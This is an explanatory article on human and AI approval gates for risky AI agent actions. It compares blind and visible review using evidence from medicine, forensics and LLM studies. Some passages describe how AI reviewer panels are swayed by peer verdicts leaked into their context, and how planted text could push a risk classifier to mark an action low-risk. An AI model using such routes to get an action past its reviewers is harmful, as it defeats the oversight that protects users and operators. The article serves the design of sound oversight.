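# Blind independent review, consensus rules and escalation for high-risk AI agent actions

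## How an AI agent's high-risk action is sent for approval

In blind independent review, several people or AI models judge an AI agent's proposed action before the agent takes it, and none of them can see another's verdict before giving their own. A fixed rule turns the verdicts into a decision, and when the reviewers disagree, the action goes to someone with more time or authority. The method suits high-risk actions, meaning those whose harm would be large or hard to undo, such as deleting live data or moving money. Many agents already have a simpler safeguard, in which one person reads a request and clicks approve or reject. Whether a more elaborate method is justified depends on the mistakes that one person makes.

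### Agents and tool calls

An AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that plans and carries out a series of steps towards a goal that a user sets. A chatbot produces text for a person to read, but an agent also produces tool calls, which are structured requests that name a tool, such as a database client or a payment service, and give the parameters for running it. The software around the model runs the tool and returns the result, and the model produces the next call, until the task is finished. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), calls the range of things an agent can do its action-space. This depends on the agent's tools and the permissions that come with them. For example, an agent can damage a database if it has write access, but not if it can only read it.

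Suppose a company asks its coding agent to delete closed accounts from its customer database. The agent writes a migration, a script that changes a database's structure or contents, and proposes to run it on the production database, the live one the business depends on. The script deletes every row that meets a condition. An error in a single line could make the condition also match accounts that customers have paused, and the script would then delete the records of people who are still customers.

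*AgentTrust* (2026) describes a system for checking tool calls before they run. The system represents each action as seven fields: a category (such as file deletion or database query), the tool's name, a plain-language description, the parameters, the raw payload, a session identifier and a timestamp. For the migration, the payload is the script itself. A reviewer who sees only a description such as "remove closed accounts" cannot catch the faulty condition.

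### From proposal to record

An approval gate holds a proposed action until the required verdicts are in. Of the agent defences catalogued in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), only approval gates pause the agent so that a human can decide. Products with approval gates include Claude Code, Codex, Cursor, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI, all of which are tools for programmers.

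Amazon Web Services (AWS) describes the steps in *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*. The agent proposes the migration as a tool call, and the system intercepts the call before it runs. A classifier then assigns the call to a risk tier. AWS suggests a baseline in which read-only operations run without review and low-risk writes need one reviewer's approval. Financial transactions, data deletion and external communications need stricter approval, which can mean one reviewer, several reviewers or confirmation through a separate channel, depending on the organisation's policy. The migration deletes data, so the system holds it for this stricter approval.

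In AWS's workflow service, the workflow issues a token and pauses, then resumes only when an approval application returns the token with a success or failure message. Before notifying a reviewer, the system stores the proposed action, the agent's reasoning, the data it relied on and the likely consequences. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* adds a history of what the agent has done so far. IMDA recommends giving reviewers short, clear requests rather than long logs, and warns that a model's written reasoning may not faithfully explain what the agent did. Reviewers therefore need to check any script the agent proposes to run, not just its reasoning.

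Here, a reviewer is a person or AI model that judges a proposed action and did not propose it. The reviewer's verdict is a recorded decision to approve or reject one exact action. Some products, such as the agent framework LangChain, also let the reviewer edit the action's parameters before approving it. Editing the parameters creates a different action, so approval of the original does not cover the edited version. In a single-approver design, one reviewer's approval is enough for the action to proceed.

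If nobody answers in time, AWS advises passing the request to a second reviewer or to management, or falling back to a safe default, which usually means blocking the operation. A fail-closed gate blocks the operation whenever a verdict is missing, late or invalid. If a reviewer does answer in time, the migration runs only if they approve it. Either way, the system logs the operation, the reviewer, the times of the notification and response, the decision and any escalation.

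### Which actions count as high-risk

People who face a constant stream of approval prompts start approving by reflex, which engineers call approval fatigue, and AWS lists human review of every action as a common mistake. Systems therefore sort actions before sending any to a human. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes three stages: rules block dangerous actions, other rules let low-risk actions through, and a human reviews the rest.

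Impact and reversibility are the main factors in judging an action's risk. Huang and Zhou classify actions on those two scales alone. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five other cyber security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, adds likelihood. It names system resets and the deletion of critical records as points where a human should approve. IMDA illustrates reversibility by comparing an agent that schedules meetings, which it can reschedule, with one that sends emails outside the company, which it cannot take back. Reversibility can depend on circumstances as much as on the command. The migration, for example, may be permanent unless there is a recent, tested backup, in which case undoing it is only a nuisance.

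Whether an action reaches outside the organisation is a separate consideration. *RATION* (2026), a proposal for access control based on measured risk, sorts tools into those that read data, those that write it and those that start an interaction with an external party. The automatic check in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is meant to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

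IMDA suggests four triggers for human approval: high stakes, irreversibility, atypical behaviour and limits that users set for themselves. Atypical behaviour includes an agent opening a system outside its normal work or choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. IMDA recommends refusing by default any kind of action that no approval policy yet covers. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) sorts tool calls into those to execute, those to refer to a human and those to refuse. Its criteria send a call to a human when a safety-critical parameter is missing, when permission is hearsay, or when the instruction could refer to several different objects. For example, an order to delete "the old customer table" would go to a human if the database had two old customer tables.

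The agent should not decide whether its own action needs approval. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors give that decision to the system's designers or operators. AWS also rules out relying on any language model that reads the same untrusted content as the request, because an attacker could plant text there that persuades the model to mark the request as low-risk. It wants fixed rules to make the final decision. *RATION* does use a language model, but the model classifies each tool from the tool's declared interface before any request arrives. An attacker therefore can't use the request to influence the classification, but might still be able to use the tool's own description.

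The tiers in use vary considerably. AWS has three: autonomous, notify (the action proceeds and an operator is told) and approve. IMDA reports that the company Dayos scored every type of internal IT ticket by severity, reversibility and whether a human could realistically review each step. Its agent handles 60% of tickets alone, mostly requests like password resets. For another 30%, it diagnoses the problem and an engineer approves the fix. It does no work on the remaining 10%, which include production deployments and security changes.

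At Dayos, then, the migration might never reach a gate, because the agent would have no authority to propose it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors similarly advise in their introduction that organisations use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Yet they also recommend approval by several agents for moderate stakes, and by several agents plus a human for high stakes, which would be pointless if nobody gave agents high-stakes work. An approval gate is for organisations that have decided to allow such work. It protects only against actions that the classifier sends to it, so if the rules wrongly classify the migration as a routine write, the migration will skip the stricter review, however good that review is.

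### The older rule of two people

Requiring a second person to approve an action is a much older practice than AI agents. In the crews that control American Minuteman nuclear missiles, two officers must agree that a launch order is valid. They compare its code with a sealed authenticator kept in a safe with two locks, and each officer can open only one. They then turn two keys at the same time, in slots too far apart for one person to reach both, and the crew of another launch centre must do the same. Banks have a milder version, the maker–checker or "four eyes" rule, in which one employee enters a transaction and another authorises it. The general principle is separation of duties, which divides a process between people so that, for example, the person who authorises a payment does not also hold the money and keep the books.

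These rules mainly guard against a person acting alone. The US Air Force says its rule is meant to prevent an accidental or malicious launch by one person, and under maker–checker a dishonest bank clerk needs an accomplice. Separation of duties is also officially meant to prevent errors, but the rules do little to achieve this. For example, after a co-pilot locked the captain out and deliberately crashed Germanwings Flight 9525 in 2015, European regulators required a member of the cabin crew to enter the cockpit whenever one of the pilots left it. That person could hinder a deliberate crash but would rarely have been able to spot a pilot's honest mistake. German airlines had dropped the procedure by 2017.

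If the aim is to stop a lone wrongdoer, it does little harm for the second person to see what the first one decided, and often they can hardly avoid it. The checker opens a transaction that the maker has already filled in, and the second signatory on a cheque signs next to the first signature. But a second opinion is useful for catching honest errors only to the extent that it is independent of the first.

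The bank's maker–checker rule requires only one approver. When an agent proposes a migration, the agent is the maker and the person who approves it is the checker. Adding a second reviewer goes beyond this requirement, whether the gate needs both approvals or uses another k-of-n rule, where an action needs approval from at least k of n reviewers.

### Misses and false blocks

An honest reviewer can err by approving a harmful action, called a miss, or by rejecting a safe one, called a false block. The miss rate m is the share of harmful actions that a reviewer approves, and the false-block rate f is the share of safe actions that a reviewer rejects.

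A reviewer rejects requests that seem suspicious beyond a certain threshold. Lowering that threshold catches more harmful requests but also rejects more safe ones, so reducing one kind of error tends to increase the other. To reduce both, the reviewer has to get better at telling harmful requests from safe ones, which takes more information, time or skill. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports this tradeoff in an automated reviewer. The first stage alone blocked 8.5% of safe actions and missed 6.6% of harmful ones, while the full pipeline blocked only 0.4% of safe actions but missed 17% of harmful ones.

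For the migration, let each reviewer have m = 0.20 and f = 0.05, and let 1% of such requests be harmful. These numbers are illustrative, chosen for easy arithmetic, and do not come from measurements of real reviewers. Out of 10,000 requests, a single reviewer would then produce these results:

| | Approved | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 20 (misses) | 80 | 100 |
| Safe | 9,405 | 495 (false blocks) | 9,900 |
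| Total | 9,425 | 575 | 10,000 |

False blocks outnumber misses by about 25 to 1, even though f is only a quarter of m, because safe requests are 99 times as common as harmful ones. Of the 575 rejections, 80 are correct, or about 14%, so engineers whose requests are rejected will probably press for looser review. Whether they are right depends on how much harm each kind of error does. The 20 misses do more total harm than the 495 false blocks if one miss is more than about 25 times as harmful as one false block. If a false block causes an hour's delay, losing live customer records could easily be that much worse.

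A high approval rate alone does not show whether a reviewer is careful, because when nearly all requests are safe, careful and careless reviewers both approve most of them. The reviewer in the table approves 94% of requests and still stops four out of five harmful migrations. This is a reason for caution about the conclusion of gu-log (2026), a technology blog, that manual approval is theatre, which it bases on Anthropic's finding that Claude Code users approve 93% of requests. Planting dangerous commands among ordinary ones is a better test. In an Anthropic trial of this kind, described by the software blogger Willison, human approvers refused only 13.6% of the dangerous commands, so the table's miss rate of 0.20 may be too low for a person clicking through prompts.

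## How a visible verdict changes the next human reviewer's judgment

A reviewer with a miss rate of 0.20 approves 20 of every 100 harmful migrations. Also requiring a second reviewer's approval should cut that number sharply, but the size of the reduction depends on whether the second reviewer judges independently. In visible review, unlike blind review, reviewers see earlier verdicts before deciding. For example, the request page may already show a colleague's name and approval.

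### What copying costs

Suppose the second reviewer works blind and the two reviewers' mistakes are unrelated. Each approves a harmful migration with probability m = 0.20, so both approve it with probability 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04. Adding the second reviewer therefore reduces the number of harmful migrations missed from 20 in 100 to 4 in 100.

Now suppose the second reviewer sees the first verdict. Copying means giving the verdict one has seen instead of one's own, and c is the probability of doing so. After the first reviewer approves a harmful migration, which happens with probability m, the second can approve it either by copying (c) or by judging it alone and making the same mistake ((1 − c)m). The probability that both approve is therefore:

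m(c + (1 − c)m)

With m = 0.20 this works out at 0.04 + 0.16c, so every ten percentage points of copying let through another 1.6 harmful migrations in 100. For the 10,000 requests of the running example, with a false-block rate of 0.05, the results are:

| Probability of copying, c | Harmful migrations that both approve (of 100) | Safe migrations that at least one rejects (of 9,900) | Requests on which the two disagree (of 10,000) |
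|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 965 | 973 |
| 0.5 | 12 | 730 | 486 |
| 1 | 20 | 495 | 0 |

Copying reduces false blocks, because a copier adds fewer rejections. But at c = 1 the gate performs exactly as it would with one reviewer. Nobody would notice this from the log, which would show two reviewers in perfect agreement. Copying also removes disagreements that would have prompted a closer look.

The formula uses a single value for c, but people may copy rejections more readily than approvals, or a senior colleague more readily than a junior one. A value measured in one workplace may therefore not hold in another.

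### Why a reviewer copies

One reason is anchoring, in which a value or answer seen first pulls a later judgment toward it. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the best-known demonstration in 1974. People watched a rigged wheel of fortune stop at a number and then estimated what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. Those who saw it stop at 10 gave a median estimate of 25%, and those who saw it stop at 65 gave 45%. In 2014 Richard Klein and colleagues put similar questions to more than 6,000 people in 36 samples, as part of a replication project, and again found strong anchoring.

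Those experiments concern quantities, but there is some evidence of anchoring in yes-or-no decisions, such as approvals, too. *AI-Moderated Decision-Making* (Echterhof, Yarmand and McAuley, 2022) compared the decisions of 117 academics assessing applicants to a US graduate programme with the output of a statistical model that used the applicants' files but not the order in which the academics read them. The longer an academic had gone without accepting anyone, the less clearly the model supported their next decision. Echterhof and colleagues take this as a sign that a run of rejections makes a borderline applicant look better. This is only a correlation, and the model may be wrong about who deserved a place. The anchor was also the reviewer's own recent decisions, so if the effect is real, hiding colleagues' verdicts will not remove it.

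Copying can also be sensible, because a colleague's verdict is evidence and a reviewer who ignores evidence makes worse decisions. Suppose the second reviewer inspects a migration and finds it suspicious. Without other information, the chance that it is harmful is about 14%, since 80 of a single reviewer's 575 rejections are correct. If the reviewer also knows that a colleague approved it, the chance drops to about 3%, since the second reviewer will find 486 of the colleague's 9,425 approved requests suspicious, and only 16 of those are harmful. A reviewer who considers a miss 25 times as bad as a false block should reject the migration at 14% and approve it at 3%.

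So an honest reviewer who does the arithmetic correctly may overrule their own suspicion. Whether this is a mistake depends on how much worse a miss is than a false block. If it is at least 30 times as bad, the 16 harmful migrations outweigh the 470 safe ones, and the reviewer should reject despite the colleague's approval. An organisation that requires two approvals has presumably decided that misses are that bad. The reviewer may wrongly approve if they give less weight to a miss than the organisation does, or if they assume that the colleague looked more carefully than they did. The first error is easy to make because an engineer waiting for an answer is hard to ignore, and the second because the colleague's inspection left no record except a verdict.

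Sensible copying can spread when more people are involved. The economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch described this in 1992 and called it an informational cascade. In an example separate from the migration, an action is equally likely to be safe or harmful, and people decide one after another which it is. Each person has a private signal that is right 80% of the time and sees the earlier decisions but not the signals behind them. Anyone who finds the evidence evenly balanced tosses a coin.

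The first person follows their signal. The second follows theirs if it matches the first decision, and otherwise tosses a coin. If the first two decisions agree, the third person should go along with them even when their own signal points the other way, because the odds still favour the first two decisions by 3 to 2. Nobody can then infer the third person's signal from their decision, so the fourth person and everyone after them are in the same position as the third.

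The first two people are both right with probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 and both wrong with probability 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. In the remaining 16% of cases they disagree, so their decisions cancel out and the next two people start afresh. Long sequences therefore settle on the wrong answer with probability 0.12 ÷ (0.12 + 0.72), or about 14%, however many people join. A blind majority vote with the same signals is wrong 10.4% of the time with three people, 5.8% with five and 3.3% with seven.

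Seeing the earlier choices helps the third person, who errs about 15% of the time, compared with 20% for someone relying on their own signal alone. But the people who come later lose the information in the third person's signal.

The 14% figure also assumes that people flip a coin when the evidence is balanced. If they follow their own signal instead, only 5.9% of long sequences settle on the wrong answer, although adding people still doesn't help. Real people also stick to their own signal more than the model assumes. The economist Georg Weizsäcker pooled 13 cascade experiments in 2010 and found that the average participant abandoned their own signal only when the odds against it were above 2 to 1. Such a person would still follow their own signal at 3 to 2, so real cascades probably start later than the model predicts and rest on more information.

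Finally, a reviewer may make less effort because someone has already checked. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* is based on observations of and interviews with staff on children's wards, where two nurses had to sign for each medicine. Some nurses considered the second check unnecessary for familiar medicines. One said of an unchanged dose that "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today".

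Reduced effort can produce as many misses as copying. If seeing an approval makes the second reviewer skim, and skimming raises their miss rate from 0.20 to 0.60, both reviewers approve a harmful migration with probability 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.12, the same as for copying with c = 0.5. But after a rejection, a reviewer who copies also rejects, while one who skims is likely to overlook the problem and approve. Hiding the first verdict prevents copying, but a reviewer who knows that a colleague is also checking may still check less carefully.

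### How often mammogram readers copy

The largest comparison of blind and visible review comes from breast cancer screening. In England two readers examine each woman's mammograms, and each decides whether to recall her for further tests. Radiologists have used the term "alliterative error" since the 1960s for the spread of one reader's mistake to the next.

*Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) used the records of 1,119,191 women screened at 43 English centres between 2012 and 2014. For 34% of the women, the screening software was set to replace the first reader's opinion with the word "Entered", so the second reader worked blind. Of the women at their first screening whom the first reader had recalled, the second reader also recalled 69.8% when blind and 74.7% when able to see the first decision. Of the women at their first screening whom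 the first reader had not recalled, the second reader recalled 2.33% when blind and 2.32% when not.

If copying explains all of that difference, c was about 0.16 after a recall and roughly zero after a decision not to recall. Second readers nearly always agree with a decision not to recall, which leaves little room for copying to show. Even so, copying at a rate of 0.16 would have lowered the 2.33% to about 1.96%, which is below the reported 95% interval for visible reading, whose lower end is 2.15%.

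A recall corresponds to rejecting an agent's action, since both flag a possible problem. These readers apparently copied decisions to recall but not decisions to clear. At an approval gate, the same habit would turn some disagreements into unanimous rejections and block safe actions that deserved another look, but it would not let more harmful actions through. The outcomes in England fit this pattern. Of the women finally recalled, 22.1% had cancer when the second reader was blind and 20.6% when not, while the share of all women in whom screening found cancer was about the same (0.88% and 0.86%).

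However, the readers weren't randomly assigned to blind or visible reading. First readers, who had no earlier decision to see, also recalled fewer women when the second reader was blind (5.09% compared with 5.35%). They may have been more ready to recall when they knew a colleague would see their decision, or the centres that used blind reading may have differed in their staff or patients. Blind reading was also associated with fewer recalls among the 179,573 women at the six centres that used both methods. Differences between centres are therefore less likely to explain the whole effect, but they can't be ruled out.

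A Dutch study that Cooper and colleagues summarise points to the opposite kind of copying. In the Dutch system, a woman was recalled if either reader wanted it. Screening caught 83.1% of cancers with blind reading and 75.5% with visible reading, but blind reading also led to more false recalls (2.6% of women screened, compared with 2.2%). We would expect this pattern if second readers became less willing to recommend a recall after seeing an all-clear. England instead sent disputed cases to arbitration, which may have affected how freely second readers dissented. The two studies do not support a general rule about which verdicts people copy.

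The harm a visible verdict can do depends on how much a second reader would add without seeing it. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* covers 99,013 mammograms that two readers each examined blind. The first readers' recalls led to the detection of 616 cancers. The second readers recalled another 612 women, of whom 82 had cancer. If the second readers had copied half of the first readers' verdicts, they would have found only about 41 of those 82 cancers.

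### The Mayfield fingerprint

In March 2004 the FBI Laboratory matched a fingerprint on a bag of detonators linked to the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. A second examiner, who knew of the match, verified it, and a unit chief who knew both conclusions agreed. The FBI arrested Mayfield in May and held him for two weeks, until the Spanish police identified the print as that of an Algerian man, Ouhnane Daoud.

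The FBI Laboratory then convened a panel of seven fingerprint experts, who concluded that knowledge of the first examiner's conclusion had "tainted" the later examinations. The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, which had more time and more documents, was more cautious. Its *Assessment of the Causes of the Fingerprint Misidentification* found too little evidence to conclude that the FBI's procedures had biased the verifier, who had declined to be interviewed and had left no notes of his reasoning. A colleague said that the verifier had waited for Mayfield's original inked prints instead of relying on a digital copy, which suggests that he did not simply accept the first examiner's conclusion.

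The watchdog emphasized that a court-appointed outside expert, who had no career at the FBI to protect, made the same mistake. But he knew what the FBI had concluded, so his review wasn't blind. In a later talk, he described the point at which "my mind shifted toward agreement with the Bureau's identification". His error shows that the mistake could happen without pressure from colleagues, but he may still have anchored on the FBI's conclusion or reasonably inferred that it was probably right.

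The unit chief's account is the clearest evidence of influence. He told investigators that the earlier conclusions had biased him because he thought so highly of the two examiners. He had also reviewed their results without doing a full examination of his own. His account therefore shows both inference from others' verdicts and reduced effort. But he was not acting as a formal verifier, so his admission is weak evidence of how the earlier conclusions affected the man who was.

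The laboratory's records can't show whether verifiers were copying the first examiner's conclusions. The unit chief had never had to resolve a disagreement between an examiner and a verifier since taking the post in 2001, although the unit had made thousands of identifications. This could have happened because verifiers always copied the first examiner or because the first examiners were very careful.

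Much of the error had causes other than seeing a colleague's verdict. The FBI had found Mayfield by searching a database of tens of millions of people, and such a search returns the closest lookalikes as well as any true match. Up to ten details of Mayfield's fingerprint resembled Daoud's. The examiners also marked five features in the blurred print from the bag that turned out to match nothing on Daoud's finger, and there is no sign that the first examiner had identified any of them before he saw Mayfield's prints. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General calls this circular reasoning, because the examiners had read features of Mayfield's prints back into the print from the bag.

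The laboratory's reforms dealt with both problems. Examiners must now finish and document their analysis of a crime-scene print before looking at any suspect's prints, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2011). For a migration, the equivalent would be to read the script before the agent's description of it. In a standard verification, the second examiner still knows the first conclusion, but the FBI reserves blind verification for the cases with the greatest risk of error, such as those that depend on a single print.

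### Double-checks on hospital wards

Hospitals often require a second nurse to check a medicine before a patient receives it. In an independent check, the second nurse compares the medicine with the original order without help. In a primed check, the first nurse passes on information that may influence the second, such as the drug and dose to be confirmed.

In 2016, observers at a children's hospital in Sydney followed 298 nurses as they gave 5,140 doses. Hospital policy required an independent double-check for 3,563 of those doses and explained in detail how to do one. The nurses did an independent check on only 36 of the 3,563 (1%), although an audit that counted signatures would have found excellent compliance. They did a primed check on 3,296, and an incomplete check or none on the other 231.

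Observers at one hospital recorded about 72 errors per 100 doses when nurses double-checked and 71 when they didn't, counting departures from procedure as errors. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, a systematic review, cites these results to argue that non-independent checks tend to confirm what the first nurse expects. That is plausible, but the hospital's data include only 36 independent checks, too few to show whether they work better.

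The same data contain a result in favour of primed checks. Double-checking was optional for the other 1,577 doses, and nurses chose to do it 416 times. Errors were less common in those cases, at 29 per 100 doses compared with 37, although only seven of the checks were independent. The observers did not assign checks at random, so the difference may have arisen because nurses who asked for a check already had a doubt and told the colleague where to look, or because those nurses were more careful.

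Most other research on medication checks can't show whether hiding the first result matters. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* reviewed 13 studies and found only three that reported whether and how they distinguished independent checks from primed ones.

A randomised trial from 2026, *Is independent double checking superior to single checking*, measured how much a properly independent second check adds. In 41 simulated sessions with planted errors, 82 nurses from two children's hospitals gave medicines. Nurses checking alone caught 66.3% of the errors, and pairs checking independently caught 77.7%. If the two nurses' mistakes had been unrelated, the pairs would have missed 0.337 × 0.337, or about 11%, and caught 89%. The actual improvement over single checking was about half of that predicted.

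The benefit was also limited to experienced nurses, whose detection rate rose from 63.2% alone to 82.5% in independent pairs. For nurses with less than five years' experience, the rates were 73.0% and 67.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. The trial had no primed condition, so it measured the value of a second independent check, not the harm of showing the second checker the first one's verdict. The results are still a reason not to assume that a blind reviewer will miss only 4 in 100, as in the running example.

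### Correction or copying?

When people agree with a verdict more often after seeing it, they may be copying it, or it may have drawn their attention to something they had overlooked. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) offers a rare chance to examine both possibilities. It tests AI agents in simulated workdays, and an AI judge decides whether the agent passed each check on a list. To test the judge, ten people, two per task, ruled on the same checks in three stages: blind, after seeing the judge's ruling, and after discussing the case with each other.

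Individual reviewers agreed with the judge on 93.1% of rulings before seeing the judge's rulings, 96.3% after seeing them, and 97.2% after discussion. The paper also contains a blind agreement figure of 92.9%, but it excludes a second judge model's rulings, so it is not comparable with the 96.3%.

Some of the rise must have been correction. Working blind, the two human reviewers agreed with each other on only 90.4% of rulings. When two people disagree about whether an agent passed a check, at least one of them is wrong, unless the check is too vague to have a right answer. Many of the objections to the judge were therefore probably human mistakes. The disagreements themselves become more informative when divided by whether one reviewer or both objected to the judge's ruling:

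| Stage | Rulings to which one reviewer objected | Rulings to which both objected |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | 90 | 20 |
| After seeing the judge's ruling | 56 | 6 |
| After discussion | 12 | 20 |

Lone objections fell at each stage, as we would expect if many were mistakes. Joint objections fell from 20 to 6 when the reviewers saw the judge's rulings, then returned to 20 once they talked to each other. Some reviewers probably gave up sound objections when they saw that the judge disagreed, and returned to them when they found that a colleague had the same doubt. If seeing the rulings had only corrected mistakes, we would not expect the joint objections to come back.

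The totals don't show whether the final 20 rulings were the same as the first 20, and discussion can introduce errors as well as correct them. But the reviewers had seen the judge's rulings by then, and Barres and colleagues point out that this can only have drawn their answers towards the judge. The joint objections returned anyway, which makes them more credible. The rise from 93.1% to 96.3% was probably a mixture of correction and copying, but nobody can tell how much each contributed without an independent answer key.

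The judge's mistakes were also one-sided. After discussion, the two reviewers agreed on every check in 150 runs, where a run is one agent's attempt at one workday. They overruled the judge on eight of these runs, and each time the judge had passed a run that they failed. The errors a person would pick up by copying this judge would therefore mostly be undeserved approvals, which count as misses at an approval gate.

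### When seeing another opinion does little harm

Two randomised trials in academic peer review found no effect of this kind. In *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions* (2020), conference organisers varied whether a favourable or an unfavourable reviewer opened the discussion of a paper. The trial found no evidence that papers with a favourable opener did better, as they would have if reviewers followed whoever spoke first.

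This is good evidence against one form of herding, but every reviewer had scored the paper before seeing the other reviews. The trial therefore compared two orders of discussion after a blind first stage, not blind review with visible review. Unlike those reviewers, a reviewer who opens a migration request and finds an approval on it has no earlier opinion to defend.

*Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* (Liu, Jecmen and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial with 108 researchers that tested whether reviewers stick to their own first scores. One group scored a paper and later revised the scores. The trial was designed so that, without anchoring, the revised scores would follow the same distribution as a control group's. On a scale where 0.50 means that neither group tends to score higher, the result was 0.50 for the overall score and 0.49 for the evaluation score. A trial of this size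 could miss a small effect, and the anchor was the reviewer's own score, not a colleague's verdict. The result is mildly encouraging for a blind gate because it suggests that people who commit to a verdict early can still change it when they receive new information.

Seeing other opinions can also improve accuracy. In 2018 Joaquin Navajas and colleagues reported an experiment with 5,180 people at an event in Buenos Aires. Each person answered general-knowledge questions alone, then discussed some of them in a group of five and agreed on an answer. The average of four groups' agreed answers was more accurate than the average of thousands of individual answers. But the participants had all answered alone before they heard anyone else, and they could exchange reasons in the discussion, whereas a reviewer who sees only an approval beside a colleague's name doesn't learn the reasons for it.

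## How a visible verdict changes an AI reviewer's judgment

Organisations can also use language models as reviewers. A model doesn't tire, and a waiting engineer can't hurry it, but it can still copy another reviewer's verdict. Its judgment depends on all the text it receives with the request, so a colleague's approval in that text can influence it just as the migration script does.

### Why models follow other answers

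A language model writes its answer by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next, based on all the text so far, including evidence and other people's opinions. Agreeing with an opinion often leads to a good prediction, since an answer that several people have given is more likely to be right. Training on people's ratings can strengthen this tendency to agree. In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that raters sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them to a correct one.

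Current models still shift toward answers they are shown. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, 2026) tested six models on sentences with a missing word. Each model answered the same question 100 times alone, then 100 times after reading the answers of invented participants, who all chose the word the model had picked less often. If the model sometimes wrote that word unprompted, one participant raised the word's share by 22 percentage points on average, and ten raised it by 49. With ten participants, the shift ranged from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The participants' answers did not raise the share of words with a clearly different meaning.

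Several words could reasonably fill each blank, so the models usually lost little by going along with the others. But if the same pattern holds for approvals, a visible verdict will influence reviewers most on borderline requests, which most need a second opinion.

A model can also change its answer before it writes any reasoning. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) had copies of a model read each other's answers, then interrupted them before they wrote any reasoning of their own. When Qwen3.5-9B changed its answer, it had already settled on the new one by that point in 65.4% of cases, compared with 22.3% when it reconsidered without seeing other answers. The gap was smaller for Llama-3.1-8B (52.4% and 35.4%) and large again for Gemma-4-E4B (48.5% and 12.6%). An AI reviewer's detailed justification for agreeing with another reviewer is therefore weak evidence that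 it checked the script itself.

Models differ too much for a single value of c, the probability of copying, to describe them all. In *Silent Dissent* (2026), the share of agents that gave in to a majority ranged from 8% for one small Qwen model to 90% for a Llama model. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) compared 12 models and found that larger ones conformed less when at least one other participant gave the correct answer.

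### How verdicts leak into the context

A verdict can reach the next reviewer without anyone deciding to show it. If two AI reviewers work in the same chat thread, the second receives the first one's verdict as part of the history. A program that coordinates several agents may also summarize a long history and include in the summary that one reviewer found no problems.

Other systems share verdicts on purpose. In multi-agent debate, several models answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own. The method in *Hear Both Sides* (2026) also puts the previous round's majority answer at the top of every model's prompt, as an "explicit consensus anchor". The models then don't need to work out who agrees with whom, but each one also sees which answer has the most support.

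An earlier reviewer's reasons can still influence the next reviewer after the verdict is deleted. When Batra and colleagues separated the two, the reasons generally had more influence than the bare answer, although their relative influence varied by model. The next reviewer can infer from a note that "the condition matches only closed accounts" that its author would approve the migration.

### A panel that flagged everything

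*Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels* (Hu and Qu, 2026) tested what happens when every member of a panel sees the same wrong answer. The reviewers were six open-weight (publicly downloadable) models with roughly 7 to 32 billion parameters. They judged whether 200 items from each of six datasets were safe or unsafe. The items included requests to chatbots, chatbot replies and descriptions of everyday behaviour.

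A panel of six models flagged an item as unsafe if at least four of them did. Each model judged the item alone, then again after reading a message from six simulated peers, who either all gave the wrong answer or all abstained. For example, all six models considered "What's the best way to gut a fish?" safe when working alone, but unsafe after the six peers called it unsafe.

In the results below, a false alarm is a safe item flagged as unsafe, the equivalent of a false block at an approval gate:

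| Condition | False alarms, average reviewer | False alarms, panel | Misses, average reviewer | Misses, panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 36.4% | 21.6% | – | – |
| Six silent peers | 56.5% | 43.0% | 8.2% | 6.3% |
| Six wrong peers | 87.5% | 100% | 22.1% | 7.7% |

Voting improved results in the first two conditions and worsened them in the third. A majority vote corrects errors when most reviewers are right, but in the third condition the message had already led most of them to the wrong answer. When the message pushed towards "unsafe", four of the six models followed it at least 99% of the time, and four votes were enough to flag an item.

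The effect appeared even without a unanimous crowd. Among four of the models on two datasets, a single wrong peer added about 12 percentage points to the share of correct "safe" verdicts that flipped, and with six wrong peers the share reached 96%. The effect also extended to clear cases, with the models abandoning 85.7% of the "safe" verdicts on items they had scored 0 out of 10 for harm, compared with 65.0% on items they had scored higher. These results conflict with the newer models' refusal to adopt implausible words, but the models and the task were different.

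The panel's false alarms doubled even when the peers were silent. Being asked twice may suggest to a model that its first answer was wrong, though the experiment did not test this. Hu and Qu use the silent-peer condition as the baseline for measuring the effect of peers' wrong answers, so that the measurement excludes any change caused by the second request and the peers' presence.

### When the visible verdict is an approval

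At an approval gate, approving an unsafe action is usually worse than blocking a safe one, and the experiment looks reassuring on that point. When the peers disagreed with a model, it adopted their answer 75.3% of the time if that answer was "unsafe" and only 16.8% of the time if it was "safe". The English mammogram readers also seemed to copy recalls more readily than all-clears.

But the average reviewer's miss rate rose from 8.2% to 22.1%. The panel's miss rate stayed steady only because enough members were not swayed by the verdict they saw. A gate with one or two AI reviewers would not have that protection.

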